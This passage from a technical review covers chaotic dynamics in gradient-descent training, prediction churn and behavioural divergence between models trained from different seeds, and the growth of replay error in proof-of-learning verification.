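In the usual textbook sense, a chaotic system follows a fixed rule with no random input, stays within bounds, never settles into a fixed point or a repeating cycle, and separates nearby starting points exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent measures only the separation, so Kong and Tao treat a positive exponent as necessary for chaos but not sufficient. For example, if the loss has a curvature of −1 everywhere and the learning rate is 0.1, the distance between two runs grows by 10% per step, which is an exponent of 0.095. But the runs aren't chaotic, because they slide downhill forever instead of staying within bounds.

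Gradient descent can meet all the conditions, even with a single weight. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has two valleys with low points at −1 and 1. The curvature at each low point is 2, so a run can settle there only if the learning rate is below 1. Just above 1, the weight alternates between two values. As the rate rises further, the weight cycles through four values and eventually moves irregularly. It starts to move between the valleys at a rate of about 1.6, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

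At a learning rate of exactly 2, each step turns w into 3w − 2w³. If w is written as √2 cos θ, the next value is −√2 cos 3θ, so every step triples the angle and any small difference in it. The exponent is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1. The weight stays between −√2 and √2, but from almost every starting point in that range it never settles.

Ordinary training fits the definition badly, mainly because it usually settles down and then ends. As a result, the exponent depends on where the measurement stops. If a difference grows by a factor of 10⁸ in 50 steps and then stays the same, the exponent is 0.37 over those 50 steps but 0.005 over 4,000. The update rule also changes from step to step, because the program draws new batches and adjusts the learning rate. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* points out that this limits which classical theorems apply. "Transient chaos", in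 which a system behaves chaotically for a while before settling, better describes what the physicists measured.

### Exponents measured in small networks

In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained a network with 83 weights to identify which of three species an iris belongs to, using four measurements of each flower. They changed every starting weight by a random amount of up to 10⁻⁸, trained the changed and unchanged networks separately, and added up the absolute differences between their weights.

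At a learning rate of 1, the distance usually grew exponentially at the start. The average exponent was about 0.33 across 500 starting points, with five changed copies of each. This value leveled off as the perturbation shrank, as it should if it describes the growth of very small differences.

The exponent is per training step. The network saw all 120 training examples at every step, so each step was also an epoch, and the paper uses both terms. An exponent of 0.33 multiplies a difference by 1.39 at each step. At that rate, a difference of 10⁻⁸ in a single weight would reach 1 after ln(10⁸)/0.33, or about 56 steps. The summed distance starts higher, at about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and would reach 1 after about 45 steps. Applying the exponent per epoch to a run with 98 steps per epoch would give about 5,500 steps instead of 56.

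The average exponent is probably a little high. Danovski and colleagues fitted each exponent to the stretch of training where growth looked most exponential, and they dropped the roughly 10% of starting points where the fit was poor or the exponent was below 0.05. They also averaged the distances of the five copies before taking the logarithm, which gives the fastest-growing copy the most influence.

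The result also depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.01, the iris network learned steadily, and the distance fluctuated irregularly and drifted slowly upward, with no phase of exponential growth. At 5, the network learned little, and its loss switched between a nearly repeating three-step pattern and irregular jumps.

Jiménez-González and colleagues moved to a larger network with 50,890 weights and trained it on all 60,000 MNIST training digits at every step. The table sets their main result beside those of Danovski and colleagues, who also ran a preliminary test on 5,000 of the digits:

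| Network and data | Learning rate | Largest change to a weight | Growth of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 weights, iris flowers | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻² | No exponential phase |
| 83 weights, iris flowers | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | Exponent of about 0.33 |
| About 50,000 weights, 5,000 digits | 0.1 to 5 | 10⁻⁸ | Exponential phase near the start |
| 50,890 weights, 60,000 digits | 10 | 10⁻⁸ | Exponent of about 0.68 |

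With an exponent of 0.68, the distance nearly doubles at every step, so a difference of 10⁻⁸ reaches 1 after 27 steps. This agrees well with the measured curves, where exponential growth stopped after about 30 steps.

Jiménez-González and colleagues then varied the learning rate. At low rates, none of their 50 starting points led to exponential growth, but by a rate of about 7.5 nearly all of them did. The network also reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest steps at about that rate. They found the same pattern with other activation functions, with two hidden layers, with a penalty on large weights, in a small convolutional network, and on the iris and CIFAR-10 data.

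They argue that chaos speeds up training by helping the network search a wider range of weights. Their only evidence is that two thresholds coincide. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step, which would speed up training until the steps became too large, with or without chaos. The fastest rate is also only the best of the constant rates they tried with plain gradient descent. Still, the result shows that exponential growth can occur even when training has not gone wrong.

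The exponential growth happens before training reaches the edge of stability. At learning rates of 7.5 and 10, the sharpness settled near 2/η only after the exponential phase.

In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) studied the same MNIST network again, representing its state at each step by a single number chosen to preserve the distances between states at different steps. The exponents calculated from these numbers depended on the learning rate in much the same way as before. At a learning rate of 10, the accuracy curves of one pair of nearly identical runs were no longer correlated after 20 steps, and in another example the separation stopped growing exponentially after 24 steps.

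The runs then usually settled into a steady state, so their chaos was transient. At each learning rate, the researchers compared one run with 25 slightly changed copies. The copies ended close together on the one-number scale at rates below about 7.5 and spread out much more at higher rates. When the exponent is positive early in training, a small change can therefore affect where a run ends up, even though the run later settles.

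All three papers come from overlapping teams that used similar methods, so they aren't independent replications. All their experiments also used full batches, so they cannot confirm the broader claim that Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf made in the title of a 2022 paper, *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*. Jiménez-González and colleagues list the effect of random batches as an open question.

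### Large steps on a rippled loss

The strongest proof of chaos in gradient descent is Kong and Tao's, which covers rippled losses with a single weight. They proved that, under mild conditions on the overall shape of the loss, gradient descent at any sufficiently low fixed learning rate becomes chaotic once the ripples are fine enough. They used the Li–Yorke definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points whose trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and separate again.

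That theorem does not extend easily to many weights, but the exponent can be estimated there too. If ε sets the height and width of the ripples, and training visits all parts of them in a representative way, then

λ ≈ m + ln(η/ε)

where m depends on the shape of the ripples. For ripples of the form ε sin(x/ε), m is −ln 2. One of Kong and Tao's examples has a learning rate of 0.1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, which gives an exponent of 10.8. Each step then multiplies a small difference by about 50,000. A difference of 10⁻⁸ becomes wider than a whole ripple in one step, after which the exponent no longer describes its growth. A very large exponent may therefore apply over only a tiny range of distances.

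Fine ripples and large steps do not always lead to chaos. Kong and Tao also constructed losses on which every run stays bounded and the only possible long-run state is a fixed point.

They suggest that noisy training data could give a real network's loss this rippled shape. To test for the predicted behavior, they trained a small network to predict the noise of aircraft wing sections. Training settled at a minimum with a learning rate of 0.0005, but at 0.02 it kept moving indefinitely, with a stable long-run distribution. This continued motion fits the standard definition of chaos better than the MNIST runs that settled, but the experiment does not show that ripples caused it.

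### The sign of the exponent at a minimum

If weights fit every training example perfectly, the gradient of every batch is zero, so a run that reaches them exactly stays there whatever batches follow. Chemnitz and colleagues present a stability theorem which says that a run starting near such weights can converge to them if the limiting exponent is negative, but not if it is positive.

In a large network, the flat directions alone would keep the largest Lyapunov exponent from falling below zero, so the test has to be limited to the directions that affect the fit.

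Random batches can reverse the sign in either direction. Suppose a model has one weight, two training examples and a learning rate of 0.1, so that full-batch training is stable when the average curvature is below 20:

| Curvature of the two examples | Full-batch factor per step | Factors with one random example per step | Exponent with random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 35 | −0.8 (stable) | 0.9 and −2.5 | 0.41 (unstable) |
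| 9 and 35 | −1.2 (unstable) | 0.1 and −2.5 | −0.69 (stable) |

An exponent from full-batch training can therefore have the wrong sign for the same model trained on random batches at the same learning rate.

The sign of the exponent at one minimum doesn't settle whether training is chaotic, because a run may leave a minimum with a positive exponent and settle at a flatter one, and differences that shrink near a minimum with a negative exponent may already have grown a great deal on the way there. Danovski and colleagues tested the late stage of training by perturbing the iris network after 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The distance between the original and perturbed runs mostly stayed about the same or shrank slowly, often after a sharp initial drop, though it occasionally grew. They suggest that the network had many flat directions and only a few in which differences shrank.

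The theorem doesn't directly cover language-model pretraining. Language models don't fit their training text perfectly, and they train on cross-entropy loss. Even a network that classifies every example correctly can keep lowering this loss by enlarging its outputs, which raises its confidence in the right answers, so there may be no finite weights at which training would settle. Danovski and colleagues think this is the most likely reason their iris runs kept drifting apart at the low learning rate.

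### Exponential growth and the "Butterfly Effect" curves

The argument for calling early training chaotic is that differences between runs grow exponentially at the learning rates that train small networks fastest, and that this happens in several kinds of network. Sun and colleagues did not measure an exponent for their ResNet-56, but the difference between their runs also rose quickly at first and then leveled off.

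The main evidence against training being chaotic comes from Kwok and colleagues, who found that differences between their ResNet-20 runs did not grow exponentially. A linear approximation had led them to expect exponential growth. Their training recipe was more realistic, with random batches of 128 images and a learning rate that rose to 0.1 and then fell.

The linear approximation gives only an upper limit on the distance between runs. If λ is the largest growth rate at any step, the distance after t steps is at most the size of the perturbation times e^(λt), so slower growth does not contradict it. The nearly identical curves for perturbations of different sizes are stronger evidence against the approximation, because under it the distance would stay proportional to the initial perturbation, whether or not it grows. The approximation must therefore have failed before most of the steps the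 curves cover.

When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, a perturbation of 0.001% at the start left the networks 68.0 apart, and one a thousand times larger left them 70.7 apart. The best-supported explanation is that the distance grew quickly and then reached a ceiling. Danovski and colleagues saw this pattern in a preliminary MNIST test, where the ceiling depended on the learning rate. For Kwok and colleagues' runs, however, the ceiling is inferred only from the final distances, and they leave the cause open.

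The ResNet-20 may have had an exponential phase too short to detect. Fifty-six steps are 0.2% of a 25,000-step run, and if the researchers recorded the distance every 100 steps, exponential growth at 0.33 per step would be over before the first reading. This is a conjecture, complicated by the learning rate, which took 500 steps to reach its maximum and was only about 0.011 at step 56. Low learning rates removed the exponential phase in the iris network, so any such phase in the ResNet-20 might have started later or lasted longer.

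The perturbations may have started too large for exponential growth to show clearly. In the main ResNet-20 experiments, the smallest perturbation of all the weights was 0.01% of their initial size. At a growth rate of 0.33 per step, it would match that initial size in 28 steps, half as many as a perturbation starting at 10⁻⁸ would need. Danovski and colleagues found some support for this explanation on MNIST, where the exponential rise became clearer as they perturbed fewer weights.

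Size alone is unlikely to explain everything, because Kwok and colleagues also saw barriers after changing just one weight. Rounding may matter in that case, since two runs with slightly different weights also round differently at every step. If the original change is smaller than these rounding differences, the rounding differences soon outweigh it, and changes of very different sizes would lead to similar curves. No experiment here has isolated that effect.

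The exponent depends on the training setup, since the same iris network had an exponent of about 0.33 at one learning rate and no exponential growth at another. Learning rates can't be compared directly between networks, because growth depends on the learning rate multiplied by the curvature. The ResNet-20 may have had a much smaller exponent, or the difference between its runs may have grown in another way, such as through sudden jumps when neurons switched on in one run and off in the other.

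A direct test would record the distance between runs at every step for the first few hundred steps, using perturbations of several sizes. It would need double precision because float32 would round away the smallest changes. If the growth is exponential, the curves will be parallel on a logarithmic scale. At an exponential growth rate of 0.33 per step, making the perturbation ten times smaller would delay saturation by seven steps. If the curves merge from the start, saturation of a smooth exponential can't be the explanation.

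### From small networks to large transformers

The networks in these measurements had between 83 and about 790,000 weights. They trained on the same full dataset at every step, with plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate. Large language models have billions of weights and usually train on new text at every step, typically with adaptive optimizers and a changing learning rate. The measurements show that small differences can grow exponentially in a network that still trains successfully, but the measured growth rates can't be assumed to hold for a transformer.

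Transformers can show some of the same behavior. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes a one-block transformer trained by full-batch gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.137, its loss alternated slightly up and down with each step. Higher learning rates made the oscillation irregular, and in some ranges, learning rates that worked lay between others that made training diverge. Irregular oscillation is a common sign of chaos, but this was again a small model trained without random batches or an adaptive optimizer.

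The 1-billion-parameter reruns by Chang and colleagues give a rough check on the size of the exponent. The runs differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after step 1 and by about 2% at step 100. Growth at 0.33 per step would have made the difference as large as the weights within about 40 steps. The difference actually grew by a factor of 8,000, which is an average exponent of 0.09 per step. That growth includes the effect of later rounding errors, so the first difference alone grew more slowly than 0.09 per step, unless the later errors happened to cancel earlier ones.

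Those two readings do not show that the growth was exponential. Pretraining usually starts with a very low learning rate that rises over many steps, and errors in the updates tend to rise with it. If each step's error were larger than the last by the size of the first one, a hundred errors could add up to about 1.3% without amplification, compared with only 0.025% if they all stayed the size of the first. Both totals assume that every error points the same way, which is unlikely, so some amplification is likely, but its rate is uncertain.

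Even a reliable figure for the first 100 steps would not hold for the rest of the run, because the sensitivity of Liu and colleagues' small language model varied widely between checkpoints and seeds.

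## How differently two diverged models behave

When the difference between two training runs stops growing, their weights may be almost as far apart as those of unrelated models. That distance is a poor predictor of how the two models would answer a question. Two models can differ in their weights, internal representations, answers or average quality, and they often differ in one of these ways without the others.

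### Weights, representations, answers and average quality

Weights can change a good deal with almost no effect on behavior. In the twelve fine-tuning repeats by Chang and colleagues, numerical noise moved the weights about a quarter as far apart as changing the random seed did. Yet the refusal rates of each model and its repeat had a corrected correlation of 0.9999 across prompts.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal representations, which are the values a network computes between its input and output. The classifiers scored similarly across seeds, so the models held similar information, though each could have arranged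 it differently.

The same models often disagreed on multiple-choice questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For most of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. If two models choose each of four options equally often, they would disagree on 75% of questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means that they disagree on half as many, or 37.5%.

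Average quality is usually similar across seeds, but some runs turn out worse. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions, with these results:

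| Result | Questions | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84 | Yes |
| Only A right | 6 | No |
| Only B right | 6 | No |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 3 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 1 | No |

Both models have 90% accuracy, but they disagree on 13 questions, so prediction churn is 13%. Replacing A with B would leave the score unchanged while turning six right answers into wrong ones.

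### Prediction churn from 2016 to 2021

Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, defined churn with product updates in mind, where the new version of a classifier is trained with more data or extra features. Needless changes in its answers confuse users and make it harder to prove that an update helps. In the earlier example of classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy, the team needs to check only ten changed answers to get a statistically significant result if churn is 1%, but almost 1,000 if it is 19%.

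Their remedy was to train the new version partly on the old version's output. If the correct label y is 1 or −1 and the old version's output is f(x), the new training target is

αf(x) + (1 − α)y where the old version was right

εy where it was wrong

A larger α keeps the new model closer to the old one, and a smaller ε puts less weight on correcting the old model's mistakes. Setting both to 0.5 reduced churn by 14% to 46% across three datasets and three learning methods, none of them neural networks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. A more elaborate variant, which first trained a chain of 30 models on altered data, reduced churn by only about 28% on average, compared with 25% for the simple one.

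Researchers later applied the idea to neural networks retrained with little or no change. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) tested codistillation, in which two copies train together and each learns partly from the other's predictions. On an advertising dataset, codistillation reduced the average difference between retrained models' predictions by 35%. Averaging the outputs of two models worked about as well, but it requires running both after training.

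*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* measured churn between image networks trained with different seeds, then tested a modified form of codistillation combined with a penalty on uncertain predictions:

| Dataset | Error rate | Churn | Churn with the combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 17.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.8% | 14.3% | 7.8% |
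| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 39.0% | 27.0% | 21.0% |

On ImageNet, churn was 5.9% among correctly classified pictures and 44.8% among misclassified ones. The models also gave substantially different probabilities to the possible answers, so near-ties didn't explain the churn.

The combined remedy doubles the computation needed for training, though accuracy also rose slightly on all five datasets. An older method, which trains two models and then a third to imitate their combined predictions, triples the computation and reduced churn less. The penalty on uncertain predictions needs no extra training run, but it achieved little by itself. On ImageNet, it lowered churn only from 15.2% to 14.9% and made the networks' confidence scores a less reliable indicator of their accuracy.

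These remedies make models agree, whatever caused the disagreement. In the same paper's hardware test, GPU rounding alone caused 3.7% churn in a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 8% when the starting weights and batches also varied. That is roughly half the effect of a new seed, whereas Summers and Dinneen found the two effects nearly equal.

### Jordan's argument about test sets

Jordan argued in 2023 that when image models are trained long enough with standard recipes, differences in accuracy between runs are mostly an artifact of finite test sets. The paper is titled *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (originally *Calibrated Chaos*).

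Across training runs, a network's errors on different pictures are nearly independent. In 60,000 runs, 36.2% of networks classified one CIFAR-10 picture correctly and 60.7% did so for another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

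Second, independent errors average out on a large enough population, so the runs have nearly the same true accuracy. To estimate the variance in true accuracy, Jordan subtracts from the measured variance the amount that the earlier formula predicts for independent errors:

n/(n − 1) × [measured variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

As before, εᵢ is the share of runs that get picture i wrong, and n is the number of pictures. The result corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points on CIFAR-10. When Jordan split the test set in two, the best quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by 0.02 percentage points.

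Third, the variation on the test set follows from calibration. A training recipe is calibrated in this sense if, among the pictures that 30% of its networks call a cat, 30% really are cats. With two classes, suppose that a share q of networks calls a picture positive. Calibration means that the picture is positive with probability q, so a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

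Whatever the true label, the variance of whether the network is wrong is q(1 − q), half of that. If runs differ little in true accuracy, the variance of test accuracy is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n. With a 10% error rate and 10,000 test pictures, the standard deviation would be 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in spread from task to task.

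With more than two classes, the proof gives only a minimum variance, equal to the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes. For the ten-class CIFAR-10 recipe, with an error rate of 5.58%, that minimum corresponds to a spread of about 0.075 points. The measured spread was 0.149 points, so the variation guaranteed by calibration is only part of the total.

Calibration also predicts how often two runs disagree. With two classes, if each network calls a picture positive with probability q, two networks disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is also the probability that a given network is wrong. The argument that two runs are equally good therefore implies that their churn, the rate at which they disagree, should equal their error rate. This holds for any number of classes.

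The churn measurements support this prediction on only some datasets. Churn is close to the error rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but far below it on ImageNet and iNaturalist, where the networks must share more mistakes than calibrated networks would. This weakens the calibration explanation for those two datasets, but not the estimate of true accuracy, which does not assume calibration and gives a similarly small spread of 0.034 points on ImageNet.

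### Individual decisions, small groups and unfamiliar data

Two models with the same average accuracy can still make different decisions about the same person. If the picture that 36.2% of networks classified correctly were a medical scan, the diagnosis would depend on which run was used. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* links churn to predictive multiplicity, in which models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions. In Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry experiments, predictions changed between retrainings at 3 to 14 times the rate at which accuracy did. A laboratory relying on such a model would choose different molecules to make or test after retraining it. The changes in those experiments came from resampled data rather than rounding.

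Comparing only the final decisions of two networks can miss differences between them, because they can make the same number of correct decisions with different levels of confidence. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) therefore proposes comparing the networks' outputs before a threshold turns them into decisions.

Overall accuracy can also vary little between runs while accuracy on a small group varies a lot. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a three-point change in its error rate moves overall accuracy by only 0.03 points, about the size of the true spread that Jordan estimated for CIFAR-10. Small test samples can also widen a group's measured spread, as may have happened in Zhuang and colleagues' results. Applying Jordan's formula to each group could separate this sampling effect from real differences between runs,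 but the published estimates cover whole test sets.

Rare behavior is even harder to detect. If two models respond in opposite ways to one input in 100,000, their accuracy may differ by only 0.001 percentage points.

Jordan found the clearest exception by testing 1,000 ResNet-18s, all trained on ImageNet, on other collections of pictures:

| Test pictures | Estimated spread in true accuracy (points) |
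|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The last three collections are deliberately unlike the training pictures. Networks equally good on familiar pictures really differed in quality on sketches, for unknown reasons. A run that did well on one unfamiliar collection usually had no advantage on another, so no single extra test would reveal all such differences.

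Unstable training is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. For the larger model, choosing the best of several runs would have brought a real improvement.

### Language models trained from different seeds

In the *PolyPythias* runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement on multiple-choice answers, measured by κ, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

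Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined the same family of models more closely by comparing the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ. The divergence changed little until about step 16, then fell until step 256 as all the models learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context and moved apart. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

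The models' loss fell throughout training, so two models can both improve while becoming less alike. By the end, they agreed best on common words and function words such as "the", and differed more on rare words than they had before training.

Fehlauer and colleagues may have underestimated how closely normal runs agree at 410 million parameters. They used five of the ten seeds, including one that van der Wal and colleagues identify as an outlier with sudden jumps in its loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) shows that this run and one other outlier differed much more from the remaining runs than those runs did from each other. Comparing outputs can therefore reveal a run that went badly wrong.

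The jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues also separate the effect of the pretraining run from that of its data. They cover 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two safety-trained models per run. The average correlation in refusal rates was 0.984 for models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from runs with different seeds but the same data, and 0.779 for models from runs on different data. Most of the drop came from changing the run, and changing the data as well lowered the correlation only slightly more.

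Runs that shared only their starting weights, or only their data order, did not make their models agree more. The correlation between models was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for runs that shared neither. In the earlier reruns, repeating the whole seed raised agreement only slightly.

The overall refusal rate depended more on the data, but single runs were still unreliable. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked the datasets in the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

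### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Five of the tasks show how loosely accuracy spread and churn are related:

| Task | Average accuracy | Accuracy spread (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (matching questions) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% |
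| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC (word meanings) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 20.9% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 69.6% | 18.2 | 28.2% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 32.4% |

On BoolQ, accuracy barely varied between runs, but two models still disagreed on about one question in 20. On RTE and COPA, results varied so much that some runs probably failed to learn the task, and the models differed in average quality as well as in their answers.

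*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also found that the variance between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote. If the quoted variance reflects the limited number of test questions, independent errors can never produce more variance between runs than that. Some runs were then probably better than others, in addition to making different mistakes.

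Reinforcement learning adds variation from the text that the model samples during training. *LODESTAR* (2026) compares three runs with different data seeds, whose average scores on five question-answering datasets had a standard deviation of 0.0054. A rerun with the same seed changed the score by only 0.0010. Both rounding and the sampled text differed in that rerun. One pair is weak evidence that same-seed runs are more alike, because a gap this small would occur about one time in ten even if they varied as much as runs with different seeds.

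Models trained with different seeds can have similar success rates but fail in different ways. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results for models trained to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was about 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion. But in one 32-billion-parameter setting, the rate of failures from exceeding resource limits had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for the success rate.

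Changing the seed can even reverse a conclusion about a training method. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward rules on what it calls behavioral dependence, with three runs of each. The runs that rewarded accuracy scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and those that rewarded faithful reasoning scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. A comparison based on one run of each could therefore have favored either rule.

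It is less clear whether reinforcement learning generally varies more than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. *SD-Search* (2026) suggests it does, citing standard deviations of 0.008 for two reinforcement-learning methods and 0.007 for a supervised one. Each figure comes from five seeds, so it could easily be off by a third, far more than the gap between them.

### Behavior as evidence about a training run

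A verifier could compare a developer's finished model with a retrained one by their benchmark scores instead of their weights. Equal scores would be weak evidence that the developer followed the declared run, because many other runs would produce the same scores. In Jordan's experiments, thousands of seeds led to nearly the same true accuracy, so a developer who used a different seed or data order from the one declared would have passed such a test.

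Two models' individual answers are less likely to match by accident, but a developer could make them match on purpose by training a substitute model to imitate the declared one. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a model to imitate an earlier one is equivalent to training it under an explicit limit on churn. The churn experiments did not test such deception, and their remedies left many disagreements, so they don't show how convincing an imitation could be.

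Different answers do not show that the developer departed from the declared run. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.98 between models built on one pretraining run, but a verifier that required this level would reject the honest same-seed reruns in the same study, which averaged 0.844. A lower threshold would hardly separate honest reruns from runs with another seed, because the least similar same-seed pair had a correlation of 0.839 and the most similar different-seed pair had 0.833. The study had only three pairs of each kind, too few to base a threshold on that gap.

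Even identical weights can produce different text on different GPUs. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares one trained 1.7-billion-parameter model on two types of GPU. The generated tokens differed in about 58% of calls, while accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in any setting. A verifier comparing answers would have to rule out this noise before attributing any difference to training.

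Behavior can help answer the narrower question of whether two models come from the same pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of their 75 runs as a reference and tried to match it with the other model built on that run, using only refusal rates. They matched all 75 correctly, and averaged 98% with 50 random prompts. Identifying the training data was much harder. They named the right dataset for 24 of 50 models from runs not used as references, compared with about two expected from guessing.

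A verifier could use such a test to check that a deployed model descends from a declared pretraining run. The verifier would need a trusted reference model from that run, and a match would not show that the run used the declared data, seed or number of steps. The experiment gave both models in each pair the same kind of safety training, so a match could be less reliable if the two models were fine-tuned differently.

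## How replay error grows with the number of steps replayed

Matching answers can link a model to a pretraining run, but they can't confirm the run's individual steps. To check those, a verifier has to replay some of them and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. The verifier therefore needs to know how far apart the two sets of weights usually are after an honest replay of k steps. Jia and colleagues measured this distance for two image networks in 2021. There are still few comparable measurements, and they cover only a few values of k.

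### The log, the replay and the error

In proof-of-learning, the trainer's log has four parts:

- the weights after every k steps
- the index of every training example in every batch
- a signature of the data in each batch, such as a hash, which would expose any later change to the data
- the settings, including the architecture, loss, optimizer and learning rate

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and can publish it with a timestamp.

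No replay can check the first checkpoint, because nothing precedes it. If the run started from random weights, the verifier applies a statistical test of whether those weights could have come from the declared distribution. The test is sensitive enough that a ResNet-20 failed it after seven training steps on average, when its accuracy was still close to guessing. If the run started from an existing model, the verifier needs an earlier log for that model. The verifier then ranks the segments in each epoch by how far the weights moved and replays only the few in which they moved furthest.

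For a segment that starts at step t, the reproduction error is

ε(t) = d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ)

where Wₜ₊ₖ is the trainer's next checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's result and d is a distance. Jia and colleagues tried four distances: L1, the sum of the absolute differences; L2; L∞, the largest difference in any single weight; and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

These distances depend on how many weights a network has and how large they are. To make them easier to interpret, the researchers divided the largest error in a run by a reference distance:

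scaled error = max over t of ε(t) / d_ref

d_ref is the average distance between two finished models with the same architecture, data and initialization method, but different batches and starting weights. The L2 distance was 71.4 for the smaller network and 58.2 for the larger one. A scaled error of 0 means an exact replay, and 1 means that the worst replay ended as far from the checkpoint as two independently trained models are from each other on average.

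### One step and a whole run

The experiments used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. The replays used the same starting weights and batches as the original runs, with these scaled errors:

| Network and distance | One step (k = 1) | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, L1 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
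| ResNet-20, L2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-20, L∞ | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, cosine | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, L1 | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 0.0 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

Measured by L2 distance, replaying the whole ResNet-20 run gave a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. However, the choice of distance considerably affects how large the error looks. If all the models have weight vectors of the same length, the scaled cosine error is the square of the scaled L2 error. This holds almost exactly for the ResNet-20, whose L2 error of 0.955 gives 0.912 when squared. For the ResNet-50, squaring explains only part of the difference between the two errors, because the L2 error of 0.815 gives 0.66 and the measured cosine error was 0.383.

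Deterministic operations cut the ResNet-20's L2 error by about 40% but made no difference to the ResNet-50's. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues suspect that PyTorch's setting missed the main source of noise in the larger network. In a later blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain that the original experiments created the log on one machine and verified it on another. If the two machines had different types of chip, that could also explain the ResNet-50 result, because deterministic operations would not have removed the rounding differences between them.

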